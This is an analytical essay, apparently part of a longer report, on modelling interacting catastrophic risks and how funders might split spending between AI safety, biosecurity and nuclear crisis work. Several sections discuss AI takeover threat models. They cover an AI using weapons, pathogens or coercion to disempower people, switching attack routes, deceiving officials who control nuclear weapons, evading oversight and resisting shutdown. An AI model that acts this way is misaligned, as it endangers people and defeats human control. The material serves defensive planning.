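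Preventing nuclear war may reduce AI risk less than working on AI directly, even if a war would greatly increase that risk. In the nuclear survey described earlier, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5%. If such a war would raise the risk from AI by ten percentage points, a 5% chance of war adds half a point to that risk. A project that cut the chance of war by a hundredth, from 5% to 4.95%, would remove 0.005 points of AI risk, while a project that cut a 10% AI risk by the same proportion would remove 0.1 points, or 20 times as much. With the generalist forecasters' 1% chance of war, the ratio is 100. If war would raise AI risk by 50 points instead of ten, the ratios fall to 4 and 20. These figures leave out the people a nuclear war would kill, and saving them could justify work to prevent war even if it had no effect on AI risk.

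## How can combined risk be modelled?

A small model of combined risk might multiply a 5% chance of nuclear war by the ten-point rise in the risk from AI that the war would cause. Simpler models need only an estimate of each risk on its own. More complex models can represent several disasters that affect each other over time, but they need figures that hardly anyone has tried to estimate for AI.

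### Bounds from the separate risks

Take three risks of 10%, 3% and 1%. The first two are close to Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, as Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, reports them. An analyst who knows only these figures can still put limits on the chance of at least one disaster. The chance is highest, at 14%, if no two of the disasters can occur in the same future, because the figures then simply add. It is lowest, at 10%, if the smaller risks fall entirely within futures that already contain the largest. If the risks are independent, the chance is

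1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 13.6%

Because extinction can happen only once, two extinction risks overlap in futures where one disaster kills everyone and the other would have done so if the first had not.

The range from 10% to 14% is narrow because one risk is much larger than the others. For ten risks of 5% each, the bounds are 5% and 50%, and assuming independence gives 40%. Bounds are therefore least informative when a funder faces many risks of similar size.

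According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, Ord recommends treating the risks first as independent, then as fully correlated, then as fully anti-correlated, and checking how the results change. For a funder, the important result is how much the total risk falls when one danger is eliminated, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Assumption | Total risk | Removing the 10% risk | Removing the 3% risk | Removing the 1% risk |
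|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 14 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Independent | 13.6 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Fully overlapping | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the largest risk is best under every assumption, but real projects rarely remove a whole risk. Suppose one project cuts the 10% risk by a tenth and another, at the same cost, halves the 3% risk. If the risks are mutually exclusive, the first project removes 1.0 percentage points of combined risk and the second removes 1.5. If the risks are independent, the projects remove 0.96 and 1.3 points, so the second is still better. If the risks overlap completely, the first removes 0.7 points and the second removes none.

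Complete overlap is implausible, so it helps to know how much overlap would change the ranking. If the 1% risk is ignored and s is the share of the 3% risk that overlaps with the 10% risk, the first project removes 1 − 0.3s percentage points and the second removes 1.5 × (1 − s). The second project removes more as long as s is below about 42%. If the two risks were independent, s would be only 10%, so the funder can choose the second project unless there is reason to expect much more overlap than that.

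Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks, which would put the total risk between 10% and about 13.6%. Bad international relations, for instance, make several dangers worse at once. *Open questions* asks whether this expectation is justified. Possible exceptions include a collapse that prevents anyone from building advanced AI.

*A critique of The Precipice*, an essay by the same readers, calls Ord's mathematics of combined risk very solid but doubts his input probabilities. It argues that no evidence shows forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. In this example, errors in the inputs could easily matter more than correlation, since correlation can move the total by at most four points, while doubling the largest risk adds about ten.

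### Common causes and propagation

To choose a remedy, a funder needs to know what causes the overlap as well as how large it is. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which one weakness disables several services at once, from propagation, in which the failure of one service brings down another. Both produce correlated failures but call for different remedies.

Suppose that the power grid and the communications network each have a 1% chance of a major failure in a year, and that there is a 0.5% chance that both fail together. Perhaps power cuts cause half of the communications failures. Making the grid perfectly reliable would then also halve the risk to communications. Or perhaps both services run on the same AI software, and a flaw in it causes the joint failures. Protecting only the grid would then leave communications with a 1% chance of failing, while replacing the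 shared software would halve the risk to both services.

When two services fail together, one failure may have caused the other, or both may have had a common cause. Records of past failures could fit either explanation equally well. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know which failure came first, whether one service depends on the other, and whether they share any components. For catastrophes that have never happened, that information has to come from studying how the systems work.

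Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that expected losses add whether or not the risks are independent, provided that the analyst measures every loss in the same units and counts none twice. The common claim that interacting risks can never be added is therefore an overstatement. If each failure in the example costs $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year from each service and $2 million in total. But the $1 million for communications has to include failures that start in the grid. An engineer who assumed a steady power supply would leave those out, and the total would be too low.

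### A formula for one causal link

The simplest causal model has one danger that may multiply another, as war multiplied the risk of a pandemic in the earlier example. Let p be the risk of an epidemic without a particular advance in AI, m the factor by which the advance would multiply that risk, and q the chance that the advance happens. With probability 1 − q the risk is p, and with probability q it is mp. The average is

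(1 − q) × p + q × mp = p(1 + (m − 1)q)

The 2025 biosecurity survey suggests values of 0.3% a year for p and 5 for m. If q is 0.5, the formula gives

0.3% × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.9%

Of the 0.9 points of total risk, 0.3 would exist without the advance in AI, and AI adds the other 0.6. The added risk equals p × (m − 1) × q, so a funder can reduce it by lowering p, m or q. Better defences against epidemics lower p, safeguards on AI models lower m, and slower AI development lowers q over a given period. Halving p would remove 0.45 points of total risk, including 0.3 of the points AI adds, and people disagree about whether to credit that 0.3 to AI safety.

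As with the nuclear forecasts, the baseline may already include some of AI's effect. If the survey's participants assumed a 50% chance of the advance when they estimated 0.3%, the risk without the advance would be only 0.1%, and AI would add 0.2 percentage points, a third of the earlier figure. But most participants expected the advance after 2030, so their baseline for 2028 probably includes little of its effect.

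Surveys usually report medians, but the formula needs a mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose nine forecasters think AI would multiply the risk by 1.5, and one thinks it would multiply it by 36.5. The median multiplier is 1.5 but the mean is 5, so the formula gives 0.38% with the median and 0.9% with the mean. A funder has to decide how much weight to give the one alarmed forecaster, but wouldn't know this from the median alone.

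Multiplying a large risk can give a probability above 100%, as when a 30% risk is multiplied by five. One remedy is to apply the multiplier m to the rate at which the danger strikes, which turns a risk p into 1 − (1 − p)^m. A 30% risk then rises to 83%. For a 0.3% risk, the result is almost the same as with plain multiplication.

### Three layers of defence

Knowing that AI multiplies a risk by five doesn't tell a funder where defences are failing. AI might help more people start epidemics, or it might make outbreaks harder to contain. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive if it does. The chance that a given danger causes extinction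 is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. If these are 20%, 10% and 5%, their product p is 0.1%, and halving any one of the three chances halves p.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that funders should compare proportional changes, so the next grant is best spent on the layer where it cuts the probability by the largest fraction. Lowering c from 20% to 19% removes 0.005 percentage points of extinction risk, while lowering e from 5% to 4% removes 0.02 points, four times as much.

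The best layer to fund depends on the danger. A large asteroid that hit the Earth would be a global disaster almost at once, so g, the chance that a disaster becomes global, is close to 100% and hard to reduce. Money does more good spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food for survivors. When all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large enough budget should be split among them, because the cheapest improvements to each run out.

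The model needs three estimates for each danger, and each is harder to make than the last. Historians can count epidemics and how many spread around the world, but nobody has observed a global catastrophe that ended in extinction. The estimates must also cover one path to extinction at a time. A false alarm could start a nuclear war that kills everyone through a nuclear winter. A conventional war could also turn nuclear and leave survivors who never rebuild and later die out in a disaster that an advanced society could have avoided. Better warning systems would help prevent the first war, and stored knowledge and tools would help the survivors of the second.

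In this model, a risk factor can weaken several layers at once. If poor cooperation between governments made each of the three probabilities one and a half times as large, extinction risk would rise by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. An analyst who looked only at prevention would find an increase by a factor of only 1.5.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example from aviation. After a terrorist attack on one airport, controllers sent planes to another, which became too crowded to keep taxiing aircraft off the runway as usual. Two planes collided there, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. The attack had disabled a safeguard without damaging either plane. A global catastrophe could likewise disable the defences against another.

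They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers and between risks. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

Multiplying the three probabilities is still valid when they are related, because g and e are conditional risks. But the result can be wrong if a project changes one probability and the analyst assumes that the others stay the same. Suppose that careless people have a 9% chance of starting an outbreak and skilled attackers have a 1% chance. Outbreaks started by careless people become global 10% of the time, and those started by skilled attackers 60% of the time. If the two never coincide, c is 10%, g is 15%, and the chance of a global outbreak is 1.5%. Now suppose that a new safeguard halves c to 5% by stopping only careless people. Skilled attackers then start a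 larger share of the remaining outbreaks, so g rises to 20%. The chance of a global outbreak falls to 1.0%, rather than the 0.75% given by the halving rule.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Governments often use a similar product for deliberate attacks. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviewed more than 60 works on terrorism risk and found that most of them define it in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In its May 2026 report *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists applies the same formula to AI:

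Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. The formula is useful for focusing attention on whichever of these is easiest to change. Vaccination greatly reduced the risk from polio without eliminating the virus, mainly by making people less vulnerable to it. During the Cold War, hotlines made governments less vulnerable to misreading each other, and later treaties such as New START capped the number of weapons to limit the consequences of a war.

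AI can affect all three factors at once by making attackers more capable, adding complicated systems that people don't fully understand, and leaving less time to contain the damage. The factors are also harder to separate when the danger comes from an AI system itself. Weak supervision is a vulnerability, but it may also allow the system to become a threat, so an analyst scoring the two separately could count the same failure twice. The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic rather than a literal equation.

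*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that methods built on this formula can fail to direct money to where it reduces risk most. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a defender of the formula, gives the main objection that the formula leaves out correlations among its terms, which can reverse its rankings.

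Suppose a theft would do equal damage at two laboratories, which an analyst scores as 100. Thieves are ready to strike the first laboratory on half of all days, and its security is down on half of all days. For the second laboratory, both figures are 60%. The formula gives scores of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 and 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36, so the second laboratory seems to need protection more. But if the thieves watch the first laboratory and are ready exactly when its security is down, they can succeed on half of all days, and its correct score is 50. If the two factors are independent at the second laboratory, its score stays at 36 and the ranking reverses.

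Intelligent opponents make this kind of dependence likely because they look for weak points. Brown and Cox add that attackers often know things that analysts don't, and may use a published risk assessment to choose a target. Natural hazards don't choose targets, so the objection is stronger against estimates of terrorism, sabotage and war than against estimates of accidents, although accidents can have common causes too.

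The formula's defender complained that small examples do not show whether other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox reply that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are logically right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula's rankings are wrong in practice. They also object, more practically, that the formula omits how much risk different combinations of measures would remove, which a funder choosing among AI safeguards, DNA screening and vaccine research needs to know.

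Brown and Cox would replace the formula with established methods such as causal modelling and reliability analysis, which calculates how the failure of each part affects the whole system. These methods still need data, and they are hard to test when disasters are rare. In one American project to predict political crises, developers found that simple models could come close to the project's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision by relying heavily on what had happened in the previous period. A model that used nothing else would miss the start of every new conflict. A model of global catastrophe could similarly be right every year by predicting that nothing will happen.

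### Events that nobody has imagined

Insurers have a standard model for combining how often disasters happen with how bad they are. In its simplest version, events occur at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution. The expected loss per year is the annual rate multiplied by the average loss. With a 2% chance per year of an event that kills five million people on average, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. The model can represent a mix of small and large disasters, which a single probability can't, but it requires knowing the rate and the distribution of losses.

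Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts cannot even list all the events that belong in the calculation for advanced AI. Some AI disasters may be of a kind nobody has thought of. By contrast, a regulator assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to measure it.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and that both repeat the exercise regularly. They show mathematically that, under certain assumptions, this process gives better estimates than relying only on past disasters. The American terrorism insurance programme has set a precedent by asking insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack at a specified place and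 time.

Vivid scenarios could also make unlikely events seem probable, as Wiblin warned about chains of disasters. Keeping the underwriters independent of the scenario writers should help. Carpenter and colleagues expect careful estimates to ease some fears and raise new ones. But the underwriters would still be guessing how probable unprecedented events are.

The simple insurance model also assumes that disasters occur at a constant rate, whatever has already happened, so it cannot represent one disaster making another more likely. A model of interacting catastrophes needs a rate that changes after each event.

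### Interacting climate tipping points

Climate researchers have built a model of this kind and used it to recommend a policy. In *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), Cai, Lenton and Lontzek considered five large, irreversible changes: melting of the Greenland ice sheet, breakup of the West Antarctic ice sheet, collapse of a major Atlantic Ocean circulation, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions.

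In their model, the annual chance of each change is zero until the world has warmed by 1°C and then grows with temperature. It also depends on which other changes have begun. For small probabilities, the annual chance of change i is approximately

bᵢ × (1 + the sum of fᵢⱼ for every change j that has begun) × (T − 1)

Here T is warming in degrees, bᵢ is the basic rate for change i, and fᵢⱼ is the proportional effect of change j on that rate. A negative f means one change makes another less likely. The basic rate for the Atlantic circulation is 0.063% per degree, so at 3°C of warming its annual chance of collapse is about 0.13%. If Greenland's melting doubled the rate (an invented figure), the chance would be about 0.25%.

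Cai and colleagues took the rates and the links from an earlier survey in which climate scientists estimated how likely each change was and how it would affect the others. They then added the changes to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, and calculated the social cost of carbon, which is the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A higher figure justifies more spending to cut emissions. They also changed how the model treats people's attitudes to risk and to consumption at different times, so the final result combines several effects, which the table shows separately.

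| Version of the model | Social cost of carbon in 2010 ($ per tonne) |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions, no tipping points | 15 |
| New attitudes to risk and time, no tipping points | 36 |
| Five tipping points that do not affect each other | 109 |
| Five tipping points that affect each other | 116 |

The recommended policy changed as much as the price. In the original version, the world would immediately cut emissions by about 18% and warm by nearly 3°C by 2100. In the final version, it would immediately cut emissions by about 56%, stop them by 2050, and hold warming to about 1.4°C. The chance of at least one tipping point by 2100 would fall from 46% to 11%. Lenton said that taking the risk seriously "radically changes policy recommendations", according to the University of Exeter (2016).

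Most of that change came from including tipping points at all. The links between them added only $7, or about 6%. Some links raise the danger and others lower it, and Cai and colleagues chose cautious values for them. Under the recommended policy, two tipping events are also unlikely to begin this century, so one has little chance to trigger another. More pessimistic links raised the cost only from $116 to $121, whereas varying the size and speed of the damage gave costs from $50 to $166. Cai and colleagues call the damage estimates the most debatable part of the model.

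The links between tipping points matter much more once one has been passed. If the tipping points are unconnected, passing one generally lowers the social cost of carbon, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. If they are linked, the start of Greenland's melting sharply raises the cost, because it makes the most damaging change, the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, more likely. If the Atlantic circulation collapses first, however, Greenland's melting becomes less likely.

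Other results have been more moderate. A study of three less precisely defined tipping points recommended at most doubling the cost of carbon and allowed warming of almost 3°C. More recently, Jakob Deutloff, who led another study, said that passing tipping points in the Amazon and the permafrost "should not necessarily trigger others" (quoted in The Ecologist's *Cascading climate tipping points 'likely'*). Researchers still disagree about how strongly tipping points are linked, even in climate science, which has physical models and records of past climates.

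The same structure could represent AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Each risk would have a basic annual rate, and each catastrophe that occurred would raise or lower the rates of the others. If the climate result carried over, a funder planning before any disaster could often ignore these links, but would need a different plan ready for the aftermath. The result may not carry over, because people respond to disasters in ways that ice sheets do not. Fear of a rival's AI can also raise the danger of war before any catastrophe happens, so the model would have to include gradual conditions, such as tension between states, as well as sudden events.

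The main obstacle is a lack of data. Each of n risks can affect each of the others, so there are n × (n − 1) possible links. Five tipping points have 20, and the six hazards in the RAND assessment have 30. AI, pandemics and nuclear war have only six, but forecasters have estimated just one of them, the effect of AI on human-caused epidemics. An analyst could guess the other five and still run the model, but the results would depend on those guesses.

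## Is work on biological and nuclear risk partly AI safety work?

If better defences halved the 0.9% epidemic risk in the earlier example, they would also halve the part that AI adds. A health ministry could achieve this without employing anyone who works on AI. Whether such work is called AI safety matters little in itself, but a funder with an AI safety budget has to decide whether to spend it on vaccines and hotlines.

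People who think work on biological and nuclear risk should count partly as AI safety work may be making any of three claims. The work may reduce harm that AI adds to an existing danger, as vaccines do if AI helps more people start epidemics. It may deprive an AI system outside human control of ways to harm people. Or it may improve the conditions in which governments and companies manage AI, for example by keeping rival states in contact. A project can do any one of these without the others. The entries in the table are judgements, and the evidence is much better for the first column than for the other two.

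| Work | Reduces harm that AI adds | Removes means from an uncontrolled AI | Improves the governing of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Yes, against people who need a supplier | Partly | Hardly |
| Pandemic preparedness | Yes, whoever started the epidemic | Partly | Somewhat, by keeping institutions running |
| Nuclear crisis communication | Probably, by an unknown amount | Slightly, against deception | Possibly a great deal |
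| AI-company safeguards | Yes, for the models they cover | Depends on the safeguard | Somewhat |

### Harm that AI adds

The share of biosecurity's benefit that counts as reducing AI-related harm depends on how much AI raises the risk. In the 0.9% example, two-thirds of the benefit comes from reducing the risk that AI adds. If the multiplier were two instead of five, the total would be 0.45%, and the share would fall to a third.

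Pandemic preparedness helps against any epidemic, including one that AI made possible. Benjamin Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* lists it among eleven priorities, alongside research on keeping AI under control. Todd suggests regularly sequencing the genetic material in wastewater to detect anything growing exponentially, even if nobody has seen it before. Stockpiled protective equipment would keep essential workers at their jobs, and cleaner indoor air would slow the spread until a vaccine was ready.

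Some of these measures can stop an epidemic only in combination. Suppose that each infected person infects 2.4 others, and that protective equipment and air filtration each cut transmission by 40%. With only one measure, each case leads to 1.44 more and the epidemic keeps growing. With both, each case leads to about 0.86 more and the epidemic dies out. A funder who tested either measure alone might wrongly conclude that it was hardly worth having.

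DNA-synthesis screening has a narrower effect. It hinders people who have learned what to do from an AI system but still have to buy materials from a company. If AI mostly creates attackers of this kind, screening could remove a larger share of the risk AI adds than of the risk that existed before. It would do little against a state programme that makes its own materials.

AI companies' safeguards address the added harm most directly, but only in models that have them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that these safeguards are neither mandatory nor failsafe, and that some developers release models without them. Biological defences still work when someone gets dangerous help from an unprotected model.

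Nuclear crisis communication probably reduces added harm too. With a hotline, a leader can call a rival to check an alarming image or an automated warning. But nobody has estimated how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war, so a funder can't calculate what share of a hotline's benefit to count as AI safety.

### Means that an uncontrolled AI might use

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do so using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team assumed the AI's intent, so the study doesn't estimate how likely an AI is to try.

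Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads, which number more than 12,000. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the war to kill everyone, and the nuclear winter would be milder than the one that killed the dinosaurs. The team thought engineered pandemics could plausibly cause extinction, although isolated communities would be hard to reach. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but deliberately mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could.

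An AI would also need the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on after society collapsed. Vermeer recommends reducing extinction risk from AI or any other cause by cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Given the team's findings, the pandemic measures should reduce this risk more than cutting warheads would, because nuclear weapons alone probably couldn't cause extinction.

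*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI need not limit itself to these three means. More importantly, it argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than causing extinction. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

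This objection changes which defences matter. A refuge that keeps a few thousand people alive would defeat an attempt at immediate extinction, but it wouldn't stop an AI from forcing governments to surrender. Masks, filters and vaccines could help earlier, because the threat of a pandemic is less coercive if people can protect themselves. The Observatory also notes that RAND's full report treats deceiving people with authority over nuclear weapons as a serious risk. Crisis communication offers some protection against this, as long as the AI can't also forge the messages.

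Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* explains the idea in terms of a takeover threshold, the level of ability at which an AI could disempower humanity. The charity, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, wants to raise that threshold through measures such as closing gaps in pandemic and nuclear defences, creating reliable shutdown mechanisms and training officials to resist blackmail. A higher threshold could also give people more time to learn to control AI systems before they become dangerous.

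The main difficulty is that an AI might switch to another method. Let L be the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control, s the share of such catastrophes in which the AI would use a pathogen, b the share of those attacks that a defence would defeat, and d the chance that a defeated AI would succeed some other way. The defence then reduces the risk by

L × s × b × (1 − d)

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 10%, s is 20% and b is 50%. If the AI had no alternative, the defence would remove one percentage point of risk. If the AI had an 80% chance of succeeding by other means, the defence would remove only 0.2 points. Closing several routes together can therefore reduce risk by much more than the sum of the reductions from closing each alone. In the extreme case, an AI could win by either of two routes, so its chance of winning would stay the same until people closed both, when it would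 fall to zero.

People disagree about how many routes to takeover a superintelligence would have. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* warns that protecting today's infrastructure, however thoroughly, would not stop an AI that invented a weapon as new as the atomic bomb once was. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was more hopeful about defensive technology in his review of AI 2027, a well-known AI takeover scenario. A critic quoted in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replies that AI systems would produce the defences in that scenario, and could simply fail to produce any that stood in their way. This is a good reason to build defences early, because masks that people made, checked and stockpiled years beforehand don't depend on a later AI's cooperation.

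Filters that block users' questions about pathogens would not restrain a model acting on its own plans. Monitoring what the model does and limiting which systems it can reach might restrain it. A funder who pays for "AI safeguards" could therefore be buying protection against misuse, loss of control, or both.

Cyberattacks connect AI risk to biological and nuclear risk. According to 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an AI-enabled cyberattack is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence by itself, but it might give the attacker access to nuclear arsenals or information about biological weapons. Better computer security at laboratories and military sites would then block both human attackers and an uncontrolled AI.

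### Conditions for governing AI

The best argument for counting nuclear crisis communication as AI safety work is that a working channel makes war between the leading AI powers less likely, which protects their cooperation on AI. Officials who already use the channel to talk about missile alarms could also use it to report an escaped AI system, or to explain that an intrusion was not the start of an attack.

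The effect is also the hardest to measure. Supporters of almost any project that promotes peace could claim that it has this effect, which is the problem Ord raised about popular causes and risk factors. The claim is more convincing when they can name a decision about AI that the project would change. A hotline with agreed procedures for AI incidents would meet that standard more easily than a general programme of cultural exchange.

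Preparing for a pandemic helps keep courts, regulators and AI companies working while staff are ill. Giving essential workers good masks benefits AI safety specifically if those workers include the people who supervise powerful AI systems. DNA screening does little to keep these institutions working. AI companies' safeguards produce test results and practical experience that a regulator can use, although a company may also cite them as evidence that it needs no regulation.

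Resilience could also change governments' incentives. RAND argues in a separate paper on international competition that countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better might do better in the long run than early adopters. A government that believed this would have less reason to fear losing the race. But a government that felt well protected might take more chances. The Federation of American Scientists gives a related warning that resilience should not excuse failures to prevent risks at their source.

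### The 2023 case for broader funding

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post from May 2023, estimated the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It estimated that if people developed AGI by 2070, the chance of a resulting existential catastrophe would be about 12%, split almost evenly between loss of control (5.7%) and other causes (6.0%), such as a nuclear war or pandemic that AI had made more likely. The post was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and its figures are personal estimates that are more than three years old.

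The calculation starts with two forecasts from the Metaculus website, a 38% chance that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100 and a 46% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying them gives about a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Dividing that by a 65% chance of general AI by 2070 gives 26%, the chance of an AI catastrophe if general AI arrives by then. The division assumes that AI will cause a catastrophe this century only if general AI arrives by 2070.

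The post then divides the 26% using 16 scenarios, which vary in how intense competition is, how fast AI progresses, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems are aligned.

| Type of AI catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Share that is unrecoverable | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 9.1% | about 63% | 5.7% |
| Other causes | 16.9% | about 35% | 6.0% |

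In this model, loss of control is less likely than the other disasters but more likely to be permanent. The even split therefore depends on how often humanity would fail to recover from the other disasters. The post assumes at least a 20% chance of not recovering in every scenario, on the grounds that AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war seem devastating. Under that assumption, the other disasters contribute at least 3.4 percentage points of existential risk. If only a tenth of them were unrecoverable, they would contribute 1.7 points, less than a third of the contribution from loss of control.

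RAND's work suggests a lower figure for nuclear war, at least for extinction. But the post's figure also includes permanent collapse or dystopia, which Vermeer's team left out, so the two results are compatible. Neither establishes how often survivors would rebuild.

The post concluded that Open Philanthropy should pay more attention to dangers other than loss of control. It suggested giving leaders more time to make nuclear decisions, moving away from launch-on-warning policies, and regulating the use of AI in research that could produce weapons. Even if the risks are equal, funding shouldn't automatically be split equally, because the post doesn't estimate how much a grant would reduce either risk.

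Critics replied that the funder already supported work on AI and biology, and that most experts already agreed on keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions. They also argued that an epidemic engineered with AI would call for the same early detection, quarantine and fast vaccines as any other. If so, much of the useful work needs no special link to AI. That weakens the case for a new programme, but it also supports the view that existing biosecurity already reduces AI-related harm.

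### The case for direct work

Some people in AI safety think interactions between risks get too much attention. They see the danger of losing control of AI as roughly independent of most other problems, and think people can work on it directly through technical research and AI governance. For example, they think that if a large company builds a misaligned superintelligence, it hardly matters how much false information people were reading online, unless that contributed to its creation. They also treat nuclear war and AI as largely separate.

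They make an exception for biology, because AI makes biological risk so much worse. That supports spending on biosecurity to reduce the harm AI adds, but it gives no reason to think that biosecurity would make a company's AI easier to control.

The independence claim is strongest for a technical failure inside one company in peacetime. It is weaker if the company was hurrying because of a foreign rival, since tension between states would have contributed to the failure. Supporters of direct work can accept this and still argue that a researcher studying how to detect deception in AI systems will reduce the danger more than one working on US-China relations. Direct work seems the better default for loss of control, because a diplomatic project has to change a government's behaviour, and that change then has to affect what developers do.

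One reason to do some indirect work now is that AI already gives people some help with biology. By contrast, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But urgency is a poor guide to importance, because methods for controlling more capable systems take years to develop, and Axios notes that some AI agents have already acted maliciously without instructions.

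### The case for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that society should adapt to AI as well as restrict it. It observed that many approaches to AI risk concentrate on finding dangerous abilities in AI systems and changing how developers build and release them. It proposed a three-step cycle for learning to live with systems already in use.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe alignment as only one of many defences and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, no single company's refusals can stop people from getting dangerous help, and more of the protection has to come from defences outside the models.

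Kapoor and colleagues also expect human institutions to limit how fast AI changes society, however quickly its abilities grow. If they are right, hospitals, regulators and utilities will have time to adapt, and strengthening them is a sensible response to misuse and accidents. But if a superintelligence could get round these institutions, strengthening them would offer less protection, and preventing loss of control would matter more. They made this argument while announcing a nonprofit to study these questions, so they have expertise in the field but also an interest in its growth.

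Resilience also has a political advantage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* proposes it as a response to cyber and biological risks that doesn't require governments to restrict which models companies may release. But the essay acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. People don't notice the disasters it prevents, and the government that pays for a stockpile may not be in office when people need it.

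Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. The charity argues that resilience may be easier than prevention because it can build on existing crisis management. That is plausible for pandemics, where health officials know many of the measures, but less so for an AI takeover, which nobody has practice managing.

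### Dividing the credit

Return to the annual epidemic risk of 0.9%, with 0.6 points added by AI. Biosecurity that halves the whole risk saves 0.45 points. AI safeguards that halve the addition save 0.30. With both in place, the safeguards cut the risk to 0.6% and biosecurity halves what remains, leaving 0.3%. Together they save 0.60 points, so the interaction term is

0.60 − (0.45 + 0.30) = −0.15

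The projects are substitutes because biosecurity and the safeguards would each have prevented some of the same epidemics. If each team reported the risk reduction it would have achieved alone, the total would be 0.75 points, more than the two achieved together.

One way to divide the 0.60 is to give the first project credit for everything it saves alone and the second credit for what it adds, but the split then depends on which project is counted first. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each project's credit over every possible order.

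| Order of adoption | Credit to biosecurity | Credit to AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| AI safeguards first | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.375 | 0.225 |

The shares add up to exactly 0.60, which makes the Shapley value useful for reporting results or dividing costs. If two funders agreed to split the cost of both projects in proportion to the credit, the biosecurity funder would pay 62.5%.

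The Shapley value is a poor guide to what to fund next. Suppose biosecurity is already in place, and for the price of the AI safeguards a funder could buy another project that saves 0.20 points. The safeguards have a Shapley value of 0.225, but they would now save only 0.15 points, so the other project is better. If nobody were going to fund biosecurity, the safeguards would save 0.30 points and would be the better purchase.

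A funder may not know what others will do. If the chance that biosecurity goes ahead is π, the expected saving from AI safeguards is

0.30 − 0.15π

This equals the Shapley value only when π is 50%. A funder who has good reason to think a government will pay for biosecurity should use a higher figure.

A project can receive credit even when it achieves nothing extra. Suppose someone proposes a second set of AI safeguards that exactly duplicates the first. Averaging over the possible orders of all three projects gives each set a credit of 0.125 points, because either might have come first, even though adding the second set has no further benefit once one is in place.

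The same reasoning applies to people's time. *AIxBio looks pretty bad* argues that the next few capable generalists who are undecided between the two fields should choose biosecurity, because AI safety has a greater shortage of specialists in machine learning, communications and diplomacy. It accepts that misaligned AI is more likely to be an existential risk. A generalist could agree with that and still choose biosecurity, if one more generalist would achieve enough there to make up for the smaller danger.

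## How should a budget be split when every catastrophe must be avoided?

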